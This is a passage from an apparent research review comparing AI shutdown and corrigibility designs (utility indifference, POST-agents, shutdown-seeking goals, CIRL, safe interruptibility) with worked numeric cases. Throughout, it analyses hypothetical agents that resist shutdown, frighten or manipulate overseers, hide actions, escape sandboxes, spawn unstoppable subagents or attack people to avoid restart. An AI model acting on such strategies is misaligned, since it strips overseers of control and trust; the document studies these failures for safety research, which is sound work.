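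The pressure to change may instead come from violating the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others not reverse a preference between them. Thornley shows that his agents violate it. They may prefer allowing shutdown to resisting, yet prefer a plan to resist once both options are mixed with some chance of bad news. This is the same behaviour as managing the news, and other agents could exploit it through a series of trades. An agent that foresaw this might change its own preferences and become willing to resist. Thornley answers that such changes would be difficult, use up resources and probably be visible, so the defence depends partly on overseers noticing them.

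### Whether the agent is an ordinary maximiser

Max Harms, who favours a different approach to corrigibility, argues that the proposal doesn't escape expected-utility theory. If an agent has incomplete preferences but follows a rule that prevents bad series of trades, its choices match those of a maximiser whose utility depends on its whole history, including the options it has turned down. On this view, "incomplete preferences" is only a new description of a familiar kind of agent.

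Thornley grants that anyone can describe an agent as a maximiser by including enough detail in the outcomes, but replies that this makes the description uninformative. Someone who keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla looks irrational if the outcomes are flavours, but not if they are sequences of trades. To predict what an agent will do, an observer has to decide what its preferences are about. Harms came to accept that the important point is whether the agent will give something up to avoid shutdown, and the new description doesn't change that. The description may still matter for training, because Thornley suspects that complicated preferences over histories would be harder to instil than POST.

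### Small chances of survival

Rubi Hudson objects that such an agent will treat a tiny chance of surviving shutdown as if it were certain. Suppose the overseer announces a shutdown that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the agent can spend 1 now to gain 3 if it survives. The investment loses almost 1 on average. But an agent that gives the short and long trajectories equal weight counts a loss of 1 in the short one and a gain of 2 in the long one, so it invests.

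Designers could give long trajectories less weight, but the weights are part of the agent's utilities, so the overseer's announcement doesn't change them. Weights that suit a normal working day will be wrong once shutdown is almost certain. Thornley criticises Armstrong's agents for making long-term investments when they will probably shut down before the benefits arrive, and neutral+ agents can make the same mistake.

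Ignoring these probabilities can also make the agent reckless. In an example from the same paper, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. The probability that it is shut down before then is 0.99 if it steals and 0.01 if it works. On average, working therefore earns $100 and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns a dollar more than working for any given length of run, so every neutral agent steals, whatever the weights. Thornley replies that the agent will still let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss. They would have to do this for each kind of harm that the agent's preferences had left out, and usually only after the harm had happened.

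## Goals of being shut down

The proposals so far give an agent a task and then try to remove its reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. They call this beneficial goal misalignment. Most designers aim for goal alignment, which means giving the agent a goal that matches what people want, but such a goal is hard to specify and reach. Shutdown is easier to specify and reach, but useless by itself. The agent becomes useful only if people arrange things so that it has to help them before it can shut down.

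### Putting work between the agent and the button

Besides the goal, the design needs what Goldstein and Robinson call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the agent from shutting itself down until it develops an ability that people consider dangerous. In one of their examples, a robot is in a locked room whose only door leads to a second room with a clearly marked shutdown button. If the robot escapes, it finds the button at once and presses it. In another, the button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so an agent that learns to hack will use that skill to reach the button.

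Locking the agent away from its shutdown button doesn't give it a reason to work, so Goldstein and Robinson would offer it access to the button in exchange for completing tasks. Vincent Conitzer, who develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, also considers giving the agent a fallback goal of being helpful if it can't get itself shut down.

Conitzer's version has two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it quickly. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits just outside it, and an outer sandbox, as strong as the designers can make it, surrounds both. If the designers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can create a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. For manipulation, they can include puzzles about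 what other people believe and want, which should be easier to solve than a real person is to manipulate.

### The test case

Suppose the agent values shutdown at 1 and anything else at 0. The value of each action is then the probability that the button is pressed, and the agent ignores the loss of 1 because it assigns the task no value.

| Action | Value to the agent | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|
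| Leave | 0.5 | 6 |
| Block | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Press | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Prepare | 0.5 | 7 |

The agent chooses Press, the worst action for the task. Thorstad's conditions for a solution allow an agent to cause its own shutdown, so this would not count as a safety failure under them, but the agent does fail the requirement to work competently.

If the agent can't reach the button, it can't choose Press, but Leave and Prepare are still tied, so it still has no reason to save its work. The overseer can break the tie by promising to press the button if the agent prepares. If the agent believes that this raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.8, it prepares. This approach depends on the agent trusting the promise and preferring the overseer's offer to any other option it can find.

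### A goal that is easier to specify

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for the design. The first concerns reinforcement learning, where designers have to put a goal into words and then write a reward that teaches it. Nobody knows how to do this for human flourishing. Shutdown is easier to define, for example as the agent's computing power use falling below some threshold. Designers could teach it by putting a button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward for each press. The same goal would serve for any job, since each user could control a separate agent through access to its shutdown command.

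Goldstein and Robinson point out that training could still teach the agent to value pressing the button instead of being shut down, in which case it might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. They suggest building the goal of shutdown more deeply into the learning process by making all the agent's rewards negative.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this approach in idealised agents that no computer could run. The probabilities that such an agent assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising its total reward treats death as a state with a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment and receives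 only negative rewards will therefore take an action that is certain to kill it at once, if there is one. If its rewards are never negative and it can expect some positive reward, it will avoid such actions.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.9 per step for sorting boxes well and 0.2 for sorting them badly. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives −0.1 and −0.8, while being off is still worth 0. The robot would now rather be off, but if it can't turn itself off, it still prefers good work to bad.

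Martin and colleagues suggest using a goal of being shut down as a tripwire, so that an agent that becomes competent enough destroys itself instead of improving itself further. They warn that an agent with this goal is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

Another of their results is a reason to make the button reliable. An agent that learns about its environment from experience becomes more confident that it will survive, whatever the real danger, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent thinks its button is equally likely to be a dud or to work on half of presses. After five failed presses, it thinks the probability that the button works at all is only about 0.03, and it may start looking for another way to shut down.

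### Fewer dangerous means

The second claimed benefit is that the agent has less reason to keep securing a goal it has already reached. Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour entrenchment. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, is never completely certain of anything, and has the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it may be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but it can still raise that figure by making more or by checking its count. So it keeps using resources until it competes with people for them.

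An agent that has shut down can't do any of this. An agent whose goal is to be shut down is also less likely to be mistaken about whether it has succeeded. An agent can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but as long as it is thinking, it can be sure that it hasn't shut down.

This argument covers only what happens after a successful shutdown. Before then, the agent may still take extreme steps to make success more likely. Conitzer mentions that it might delay while it makes major changes in the world to suit its plan, or create other powerful AI systems to ensure that it is shut down.

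### Shutdown as a tripwire

Goldstein and Robinson consider the third benefit perhaps the most important. If an agent can reach the button only by using a dangerous ability, its shutdown reveals the ability and stops the agent from using it for anything else, without anyone having to watch the agent continuously. Unlike an ordinary agent, which has a reason to hide its escape, an agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to go straight to the button.

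Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the design would give agents an extra reason to develop dangerous abilities, since such abilities are useful for most goals anyway. They also want the environment to make ordinary work the easiest way to get shut down.

The tripwire works only if training has produced the intended goal. An agent that had learned some other goal could escape from the locked room and walk past the button. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their proposal doesn't help much with an agent that behaves well in tests so that people will release it, or with one whose goals change later.

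A late shutdown could also cause harm. Conitzer imagines an agent that works for people for so long that they come to depend on it, and then discovers how to turn itself off. He therefore recommends escape puzzles that an agent will solve either at once or never.

### Frightening people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues object that an agent with the goal of being shut down might do harm to make people press the button. A locked door doesn't answer this objection. In the test case, Press could stand for frightening the overseer. If frightening the overseer leads to a press with probability 0.9, and doing the work leads to one with probability 0.8, the agent frightens the overseer.

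Goldstein and Robinson divide the objection into two worries: the manipulation might hurt people, or it might succeed so often that the agent gets little work done. Their reply has four steps.

1. Manipulation is one case of a general difficulty, which is that designers may build the environment badly. An agent that learns to hack could also use hacking to scare people before it can open the safe.
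2. The shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. Suppose an agent that is meant to produce cute pictures of animals starts making disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. They can turn it off and change the environment for the next version.
3. The change should make manipulation pay less than work. One option is a slow shutdown, which reduces the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone, but doesn't yet give it what it wants.
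4. For the objection to be decisive, critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible. Goldstein and Robinson think this would be hard to show, although they leave it open for superintelligent agents. They add that shutdown-seeking agents that people have already vetted could help design environments for new ones.

The third step works only if the agent prefers an early shutdown to a late one. Suppose people recognise the trick with probability d and then shut the agent down slowly, which is worth half as much to it as a quick shutdown. Frightening the overseer is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5d), which is less than the 0.8 from working if d is above about 0.22. But if the agent doubts the overseer's promise and thinks there is only a 0.5 probability that the overseer will press the button after it works, d must be above about 0.89 for working to be the better choice. The better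 the agent is at deceiving people, the lower d is. The agent also has reason to doubt the promise if the overseer is tempted to get one more task out of it before pressing the button.

The second step is convincing in the case of disturbing pictures, because the damage is small and people can learn from the incident. A very capable agent might choose something much worse, such as an attack on a power grid, if that were the surest way to get people to press the button. The agent would then shut down, as the proposal predicts, but only after causing the harm.

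Such an agent might not need to frighten anyone, since it could open the safe or escape from the room. The danger comes from an agent that can do serious harm but can't yet reach its button. Conitzer would conclude that its inner sandbox was too strong. His paper sets out four assumptions under which nobody would ever build a dangerous agent:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
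- People test an agent between those two levels before they try anything more powerful.
- That agent escapes immediately and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger agents.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second rules out large sudden jumps in ability. The last may be the hardest to rely on. An agent that shuts itself down does no work, and the obvious remedy is to make the button harder to reach, but each time people do this, the next agent becomes more likely to learn to harm them before it learns to escape.

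The reply therefore holds for agents whose failures people can survive and study, but not for a very capable agent. Before running such an agent, a designer needs evidence that the chosen environment will work the first time, even if critics can't prove that every environment would fail. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties because the agent would still look for ways around them, and it would look for ways around a locked door too. An agent that overcomes its restraints will at least switch itself off, which partly answers the objection but doesn't address what the agent does to people while the restraints still hold.

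Goldstein and Robinson also suggest giving the shutdown goal only to agents in development, so that useful work isn't lost. Once these agents had shown that the development process was safe, developers could build agents with other goals for actual use. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the agents in use would then have no tripwire. Testing agents that want to be turned off would also provide little evidence about whether an agent with another goal, such as making paperclips, would resist shutdown.

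### Guarding against a restart

People can turn an agent back on, so its attitude to a restart matters. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between goals of temporary and permanent shutdown. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown and also wants to make paperclips may set up cyber defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. They expect an agent that wants permanent shutdown to have less reason to entrench itself.

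But an agent that wants to stay off has a reason to prevent people from restarting it, and it could do so by disempowering them. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar case, in which an agent considers disempowering humanity first because its attempt to shut down might fail. They answer that people might then block the shutdown, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable. They add that people who notice such a plot could let the agent shut down.

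An agent whose goal is to stay shut down may attack people to prevent them from restarting it. Suppose staying off is worth 1 to the agent and being kept running is worth 0. If it shuts down quietly and has a 0.1 chance of being restarted, shutting down is worth 0.9. If it attacks first and wins, it stays off for good, which is worth 1. If people respond to a failed attack by keeping the agent running, attacking is better only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If they let it shut down instead, a failed attack is still worth 0.9, so any chance of winning makes attacking better. Letting the agent shut down may be the safest response once an attack has begun, but an agent that expects this response has a reason to attack.

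Designers could instead specify a goal of stopping once, whatever happens afterwards, which would give the agent no reason to prevent a restart. But Goldstein and Robinson warn that in training the agent might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, and it would then need people or some other system to keep turning it back on.

### What counts as shutting down

Defining shutdown as falling below a threshold of computing power leaves dangerous loopholes. An agent could get below the threshold by moving its work to other machines. The definition also doesn't require the agent to leave things in a safe state.

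An agent whose goal is to press its shutdown button may find a way to press it without stopping, while an agent whose goal is to be off may choose a destructive way to shut itself down. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the agent aims to shut itself down by pressing the button. He also wants it to do so quickly and with little effect on the world, but this requires defining precisely what counts as a small effect.

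The agent must also have a sensible idea of what counts as itself, since that is what it should shut down. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent might regard splitting into two copies as a kind of death, or think that it ceases to exist whenever it changes. The most dangerous possibility is an agent that identifies with all its copies and similar versions, because it might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. This already matters for language models, which often run as many copies at once.

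Subagents raise a related problem. If people promise to shut the agent down once it has made enough paperclips, it may build subagents to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to give them shutdown goals too, because it faces the same risks as a human designer and would want them to be safe. But human designers also care what their systems do later. This agent cares only about its own shutdown, so it would want to keep subagents from interfering with that but would have no reason to care what they do afterward.

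### The comparison with corrigibility

Goldstein and Robinson compare their proposal directly with utility indifference. They grant that the main advantage of utility indifference is that it avoids giving the agent an incentive to manipulate people. They think its main disadvantage is that training an agent to balance task utility and shutdown utility precisely would be considerably harder than rewarding it for shutting down. This is plausible, but they are comparing a complete shutdown design with only half of their own. Their proposal also needs an environment in which working is the agent's best way to get shut down, and this must remain true as the agent becomes more capable.

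They also accept that their agent may not be corrigible in the wider sense. It may resist attempts to replace its shutdown goal, because a different goal would make it less likely to shut down. They argue that the agent can still be safe, because it will let people turn it off, and once it is off they can change its goal without resistance. But an agent that wants to stay off permanently, and foresees that people will change its goal and restart it, has a further reason to stop them before it shuts down.

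## Keeping the button working and the human informed

A shutdown button protects people only if they know when to press it, the press reaches the agent, and everything the agent has started then stops. Thornley's three conditions leave much of this out. So do Thorstad's, since he excludes deception, the repair of safety measures and the preservation of control from his discussion. Carey and Everitt cover these matters in one formal model, which they use to compare utility indifference, causal indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework on which the off-switch game is based.

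### Two decisions with a request between them

In the model, the agent makes a first decision, the human then asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. The system then shuts down or keeps running, and the outcome has some utility for the human, where 0 is neutral. For a chatbot, the first decision might be how to steer the conversation. The second might be whether to close when the user says goodbye or open a new chat window and carry on.

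The model treats shutdown as separate from the second decision because an agent can decide to shut down but fail to do so, for example if it has already created subagents that nobody can stop. Someone may also pull the plug, which shuts the agent down regardless of its second decision. Carey and Everitt then define three conditions.

- Obedience: if something outside the agent's control set the request to "shut down", the agent and its subagents would shut down with probability 1.
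- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect less utility from letting the agent carry on than from shutting it down. They may also ask when there is no need.
- Caution: if the agent shut down in every case, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

If an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human stays vigilant, the human's expected utility is never negative. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, the human asks the agent to shut down, and it does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which would give an expected utility of at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

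Suppose the overseer sees a green light or a red light with equal probability. On green, finishing the task is worth 10 to them and shutdown is worth 2. On red, finishing is worth −20 and shutdown −1. A vigilant overseer presses the button only on red, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. If they press it on green as well, the average drops to 0.5, which is still above 0. But if the agent ignores the press, or has covered up the red light, the average is −5.

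Caution rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. If shutdown were worth −30 whichever light was showing, even a vigilant overseer would have no reason to press the button on red, and the average would be −5 even though the agent would obey. Whether an agent is cautious depends partly on its surroundings. Carey and Everitt mention that a system running an electricity network may be dangerous to switch off directly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that another design works only if the infrastructure around the agent can handle the move to a safe state.

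An overseer can be vigilant without much information, because one who knows nothing can always ask for shutdown. Better information lets them stay vigilant while asking less often. Keeping the human informed is therefore partly about keeping the agent useful, since an overseer who knows they are uninformed can stay safe only by stopping a lot of good work.

Obedience covers three of Soares and colleagues' four criteria: the agent accepts shutdown, makes sure the request takes effect, and doesn't leave subagents running. The fourth, the ban on manipulation, is only partly covered. An agent that meets all three conditions can't use threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown that people need, but it can still manipulate them about other things if it does enough good to make up for the harm. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it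 more computing power.

The three conditions concern an agent's behaviour and its consequences, so they can be tested without access to the agent's internal workings. Biyani and colleagues come close to measuring obedience directly by inserting a shutdown request into recorded runs, which amounts to setting the request from outside. This kind of test can't measure vigilance, because the request is inserted whether or not a human would have made it. Vigilance and caution are also hard to program, because both definitions refer to what is actually good for the human. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who could specify this could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for instructions.

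### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantee for utility indifference covers only shutdown requests that actually arise, so it may not cover one that follows a change of mind. The proof assumes that the best plans for the task leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey. It also assumes that, whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human will ask for shutdown and some chance that they won't, and that shutdown does no net harm. The method therefore makes the agent willing to obey, but its ability to obey, its caution and the human's vigilance are assumed.

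Causal indifference makes the agent fully obedient as long as some obedient plan exists, even if the human would never ask for shutdown. The agent therefore avoids creating subagents that would keep running after a shutdown request. But the proof still assumes that the agent's best plan is cautious and leaves the human vigilant.

Causal indifference also limits how much of the shutdown equipment the agent will maintain. The agent has a reason to repair a brake that the request is supposed to trigger, because a broken brake would leave it running after the request. It has no reason to repair the microphone through which it hears the request, because it plans as though the request will be set from outside whether or not the microphone works. How much the agent maintains therefore depends on which event its designers define as the request.

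In some simple problems, according to Carey and Everitt, CIRL agents satisfy all four of Soares and colleagues' criteria. The general result concerns a different property, shutdown alignment: the agent shuts down whenever the human should want it to, given what the human knows, whether or not they ask. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent has this property under four conditions:

1. The agent can tell from its observations what the human values.
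2. The agent controls whether it shuts down.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human has observed.

The third condition excludes a nervous overseer who presses the button whenever in doubt, although such a person counts as vigilant.

Another theorem shows that a shutdown-aligned agent also ensures vigilance and obeys in the weak sense if it controls its own shutdown, is cautious, does not shut down indiscriminately, and remains uncertain whether the human would prefer shutdown. Carey and Everitt say the assumptions of the two results hold only in restricted circumstances. These assumptions are also hard to satisfy together, because an agent that knows the human's values and everything the human has seen can usually work out whether shutdown is better.

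Shutdown alignment also permits behaviour that most people would find alarming. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It has worked out what the user really wants, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them an expected utility of −1, whereas shutting it down would give them 0.

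Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when the human does at least as well as under shutdown after any change in their values and behaviour that leaves them as vigilant as before. To show that obedience is necessary, they consider a human for whom a particular act of disobedience would be extremely bad. If the agent would ever commit that act, a human with those values would have been better off shutting it down.

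### Two counterexamples

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample to both forms of indifference, an agent decides whether to manipulate a human operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not. If the agent leaves them alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it. If it manipulates them, they sometimes want shutdown but don't ask for it. Manipulation earns the agent slightly more task reward when the request is held fixed.

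The utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator, because that is best for the task if no request comes. It then obeys whatever the operator says. When the operator wanted shutdown but didn't ask for it, the outcome is worth −4 to them. Their overall expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given them 0. The causally indifferent agent does the same, since it also gets the extra reward from manipulation.

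Both agents manipulate the operator for reasons other than avoiding shutdown. The operator's silence is a side effect, like the locked workshop door in the earlier example, and any gain from manipulation is enough to cause it. The same could easily happen with an agent whose job is to talk to people. For example, a sales chatbot that flatters customers to sell more would also make them less likely to complain about it.

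The counterexample to CIRL uses two models of how manipulation affects a human. The human wants one of three things, each equally likely, and the agent can provide any of them. If the agent leaves the human alone, they report truthfully what they want. If it manipulates them, their report moves one place along the list in one model and, going by the solution that the paper gives, two places in the other. (The paper's text says that the second human always reports accurately, but this doesn't fit its solution or its figure caption.)

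| Policy | Human's expected utility if the agent's model is right | If the other model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then correct for the distortion | a little over 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Leave the human alone and do what they ask | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Shutdown has a value of 0. The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) agent manipulates the human for a small gain, relying on its model to recover the truth from a distorted report. If the model is wrong, the agent gives the human the wrong thing every time.

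Carey and Everitt say that the agent will manipulate the human whenever it considers one model more likely than the other. On the totals they give, it would have to be much more confident. If manipulating under the right model were worth 0.7, the agent would need to be about 98% sure of the model before manipulation beat the certain 2/3 from obedience. The counterexample therefore applies to an agent that is confidently wrong, which is also when an overseer most needs the button. A CIRL agent with real doubts about how people respond to manipulation would not manipulate them.

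### The remaining proposals

Carey and Everitt don't prove separate results for safe interruptibility, and they don't consider POST-agents or shutdown-seeking agents. Their conditions can still be applied to these designs, with the help of two new actions in the test case:

- Omit means that the agent stops writing the progress reports that the overseer relies on. This saves 0.5, and because the overseer notices fewer problems, it lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1.
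- Delegate costs 1 and creates a subagent that has no button. If a press stops the agent, the subagent finishes the work, which is then worth 10 instead of 2.

The off-switch row uses the version of the test case in which the overseer presses the button exactly when finishing would be worth −20. With Omit, the overseer still presses it only in those cases, but fails to press it in most of them.

| Proposal | Leave | Omit | Delegate |
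|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 10 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Causal indifference | 12 | 13 | 18, less any penalty for a running subagent |
| Safe interruptibility (Q-learning) | 10 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Off-switch game | 6 | −2.3 | −6 |
| POST with equal weights | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Shutdown-seeking goal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In four of the six designs, the agent prefers Omit to Leave. It ignores how the reports affect the chance of a press, so it counts only the 0.5 saved. The agent in the off-switch game keeps writing the reports, which are worth 8.8 to it because they let the overseer stop harmful work. That incentive depends on the agent's belief that the overseer's presses are a good indicator of harm.

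**Safe interruptibility.** An interruption overrides the agent's choice, so in Carey and Everitt's model the request causes the shutdown directly, bypassing the agent's second decision. The agent obeys because the override works, whatever the agent has learned. But the override is designed to fail some of the time during training, so the agent meets the obedience condition only in the limit. Q-learning also gives the agent no reason to maintain the override, keep the overseer informed or leave things in a safe state when it is interrupted.

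**POST-agents.** The argument that a POST-agent won't resist shutdown depends on resistance using up something the agent values. Thornley accepts that the agent might still block the button by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it because that was the most convenient site. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down. If a convenient plan had a one-in-ten chance of blocking each of three mechanisms, and the failures were independent, the chance of blocking all three would be one in a thousand. But a factory that cut off power to the whole site could disable all three at once.

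A POST-agent might also hide what it is doing, though not merely to avoid shutdown. Thornley argues that hiding would benefit the agent only if people who saw its behaviour would resist without shutting it down. He thinks they would probably just shut it down.

This may be too optimistic about how people supervise useful systems. Someone who catches an assistant making an unauthorised purchase may cancel the order and let the assistant carry on. Suppose an unauthorised step adds 4 to the value of the finished work, hiding it subtracts 1, and r is the probability that people who see the step undo it but leave the agent running. Hiding the step then has a net expected value of 4r − 1 in a long trajectory and −1 in a short one. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it hides the step when r is above 0.5. Mild corrections, which are often sensible, thus give the agent a reason to hide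 what it did that shutdown would not.

The agent's caution depends entirely on what else its designers have taught it to value. POST only removes preferences about trajectory length, so an agent can satisfy it and still leave people worse off at every length.

**Shutdown-seeking agents.** An agent that wants to be shut down has a direct reason to keep its button working and to repair it. It also has a reason to make people ask for shutdown. An overseer whom the agent frightens into pressing the button can still count as vigilant, because a vigilant human may ask for shutdown when there is no need. Frightening the overseer is instead a failure of caution, because damage done to provoke a press remains after the agent has stopped. Carey and Everitt accept that an agent meeting all their conditions might manipulate a human into vigilance, but only if it does enough good to offset the harm, and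 a shutdown-seeking agent has no such reason to do good.

### Subagents that keep working

The proposals treat successors differently, as the Delegate column shows. A utility-indifferent agent plans as though the button will never be pressed, so it has no reason to create a subagent whose only purpose is to take over after a press. Q-learning gives the same result. But both kinds of agent will create subagents that speed up their ordinary work, whether or not anyone can stop those subagents.

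The agent in the off-switch game treats a subagent without a button as dangerous for the same reason it values its own button. It would give up as much to put a button on a subagent doing the same job as to repair its own button. In the earlier example with a perfect overseer, it would give up to 6 when it was 70% confident and up to 0.2 when it was 99% confident.

Causal indifference needs a shutdown utility that penalizes leaving a subagent running. Without the penalty, Delegate would be worth 18 and the agent would choose it. A penalty above 6 makes Delegate worse than Leave. Carey and Everitt's version includes such a penalty.

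The POST-agent, which has no separate shutdown utility, chooses Delegate. With equal weights, Delegate is worth 9 and Prepare is worth 7. Both actions make a short trajectory more productive, and the agent's reason for saving its work is also a reason to create a subagent that will finish it. This assumes that the agent values work done after its shutdown. If it didn't, it would not create the subagent, but it would also have no reason to write notes for whoever takes over. Designers could train it to count a running subagent as a loss in short trajectories, which would serve the same purpose as the penalty in causal indifference.

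Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer subagents that will shut down, but gives several reasons to think the problem is manageable. The easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and a copy will also satisfy POST. To make an equally capable subagent that doesn't satisfy POST, the agent would probably have to run a training process, and would then have to solve its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. It is easier for people to watch for attempts to make such subagents than for every possible way of resisting shutdown, and the agent will probably make these attempts in the open.

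The point about copying holds for an agent that has to build its own subagents. An agent with internet access could instead use a system that another company trained, or leave an ordinary program running on a rented server, and neither would have learned POST. Even a perfect copy stops only if the shutdown signal reaches it. POST removes the copy's motive to block the signal, but someone still has to know that the copy exists and connect it to the button.

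### The six failures compared

The table compares the proposals on the six failures described at the start. Causal indifference has its own column because it differs from utility indifference on several of them. The entries describe what each design gives the agent a reason to do, assuming its designers built it as intended.

| Failure | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch game | POST | Shutdown-seeking goals |
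|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Only if a press carries news about the task | May disarm other means of stopping it | Yes, once it models its own shutdown | Yes, if confident enough and the overseer errs | Rarely, if resisting has a cost | No, but may resist a restart |
| Seeking shutdown | After bad news | No | No, if it can see how the task is going | No | After bad news | Yes, by design |
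| Neglecting the button | Yes | Only the part before the request | Yes | Not while uncertain | Yes, for the part that delivers the signal | No |
| Misleading the overseer | As a side effect | As a side effect | As a side effect | If its model of people is wrong, or they misread its signals | As a side effect, or to protect its work from correction | To provoke a press |
| Creating subagents that do not shut down | If they help the task | No, with a large enough penalty | If they help the task | Not while uncertain | Yes, unless trained to count them as a loss | If they speed up its own shutdown |
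| Losing usefulness | Wastes work when stopped | Prepares too much or too little if the weights are wrong | Plans badly around regular stops | Waits for approval | Misjudges investments when shutdown is near | Stops work if it finds an easier way to the button |

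## How much error each proposal can bear

The comparison so far assumes that designers build each agent exactly as intended. In practice, programmers make mistakes and training is imprecise, so it also matters what a slightly faulty version of each agent would do. A fault can lead an agent to resist shutdown, shut down needlessly or do little useful work. Resistance is the hardest to fix, because people may no longer be able to stop the agent and correct it.

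Defenders of incomplete preferences say that even a small error would break utility indifference because, as Thornley points out, any improvement to either option creates a preference. If the formula called for a compensation of 8 and the agent received 7.99, it would slightly prefer to stay on.

### Recomputing the payment

The natural reply is that the compensation changes with the value of finishing the task. Suppose that value rises from 10 to 1,000. A fixed compensation of 8 would be 990 too low, but the formula of Soares and colleagues raises the compensation to 998, so the agent stays indifferent.

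The agent can also be badly wrong about the world and still be indifferent, because both terms in the formula are its own expectations. If it thinks finishing is worth 20 when it is worth 10, the compensation comes to 18, which is the right amount for an agent with that belief. Indifference fails only when the compensation is calculated from different expectations than the ones the agent uses to choose its actions. This could happen if a separate program calculated the compensation from a rough copy of the agent's model, or updated it once a day while the agent's prospects changed every minute.

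It could also happen if designers had to train the agent to be indifferent instead of programming it to be. Thornley notes that Armstrong's proposal specifies a utility function but gives no method for instilling it, and Carey and Everitt describe the compensation as "finely tuned". Recomputing the compensation adjusts it for changing circumstances, but the new figure can still be wrong.

### A gain from taking the button apart

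Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* raises a different problem, which concerns an agent that receives the naive compensation described earlier and can avoid the states in which people can shut it down. If avoiding these states reduces the agent's utility even slightly, it doesn't avoid them, and the human can stop it if it is faulty. But if the agent gains even slightly from reusing the button's hardware or computing resources, it avoids the button, and then no instructions from the human can prevent a faulty agent from causing a loss of 50. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

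The safer baseline is what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. It includes the gain from the parts, so that gain no longer determines the agent's choice. But Carey objects that an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no defined choice. Something unrelated to safety, such as the order in which the program lists its options, might then decide whether the agent keeps its button.

Carey also considers but rejects having the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. This agent is indifferent whenever it can shut down, so it would always defer, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

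The objection about undefined choices applies only partly to the formula of Soares and colleagues, because Leave and Block tie under it only if blocking doesn't reduce the value of the work. But even a small gain from blocking would lead the agent to block. If taking the button apart added 0.1 to the value of the work, the agent would expect 10.1 from doing so and 10 from leaving the button alone.

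A POST-agent has the same weakness. Suppose the button's parts add 0.1 utility whether the trajectory is long or short. Taking the button apart is then worth 10.1 in a long trajectory and 2.1 in a short one, compared with 10 and 2 for Leave, so Neutrality requires the agent to take it apart. The assumption that resisting is costly fails when the button has useful parts.

Thornley expects resisting shutdown to have a downside for the agent in almost all situations, and suggests ways to make this true in more of them. People could pledge to stop supporting or trading with any agent they catch resisting. Designers could also train agents to dislike resisting. Even a weak and inconsistent dislike would help, since a dislike worth 0.2 would outweigh the 0.1 gained from the parts. This training would work equally well for a utility-indifferent agent.

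### How large an error has to be

The test case can show how much error each design tolerates. The calculation below is new, not taken from Thornley or Carey, and covers only Leave and Block.

Suppose the compensation falls short by s. The two actions are then worth

Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − s) = 10 − 0.5s

Block: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (9 − s) = 9 − 0.1s

The agent blocks the button if the shortfall s is above 2.5, which is 31% of the correct payment. With a smaller shortfall, it would rather stay on but has too little to gain from blocking. The proposal therefore tolerates much more error than its description as a knife edge suggests.

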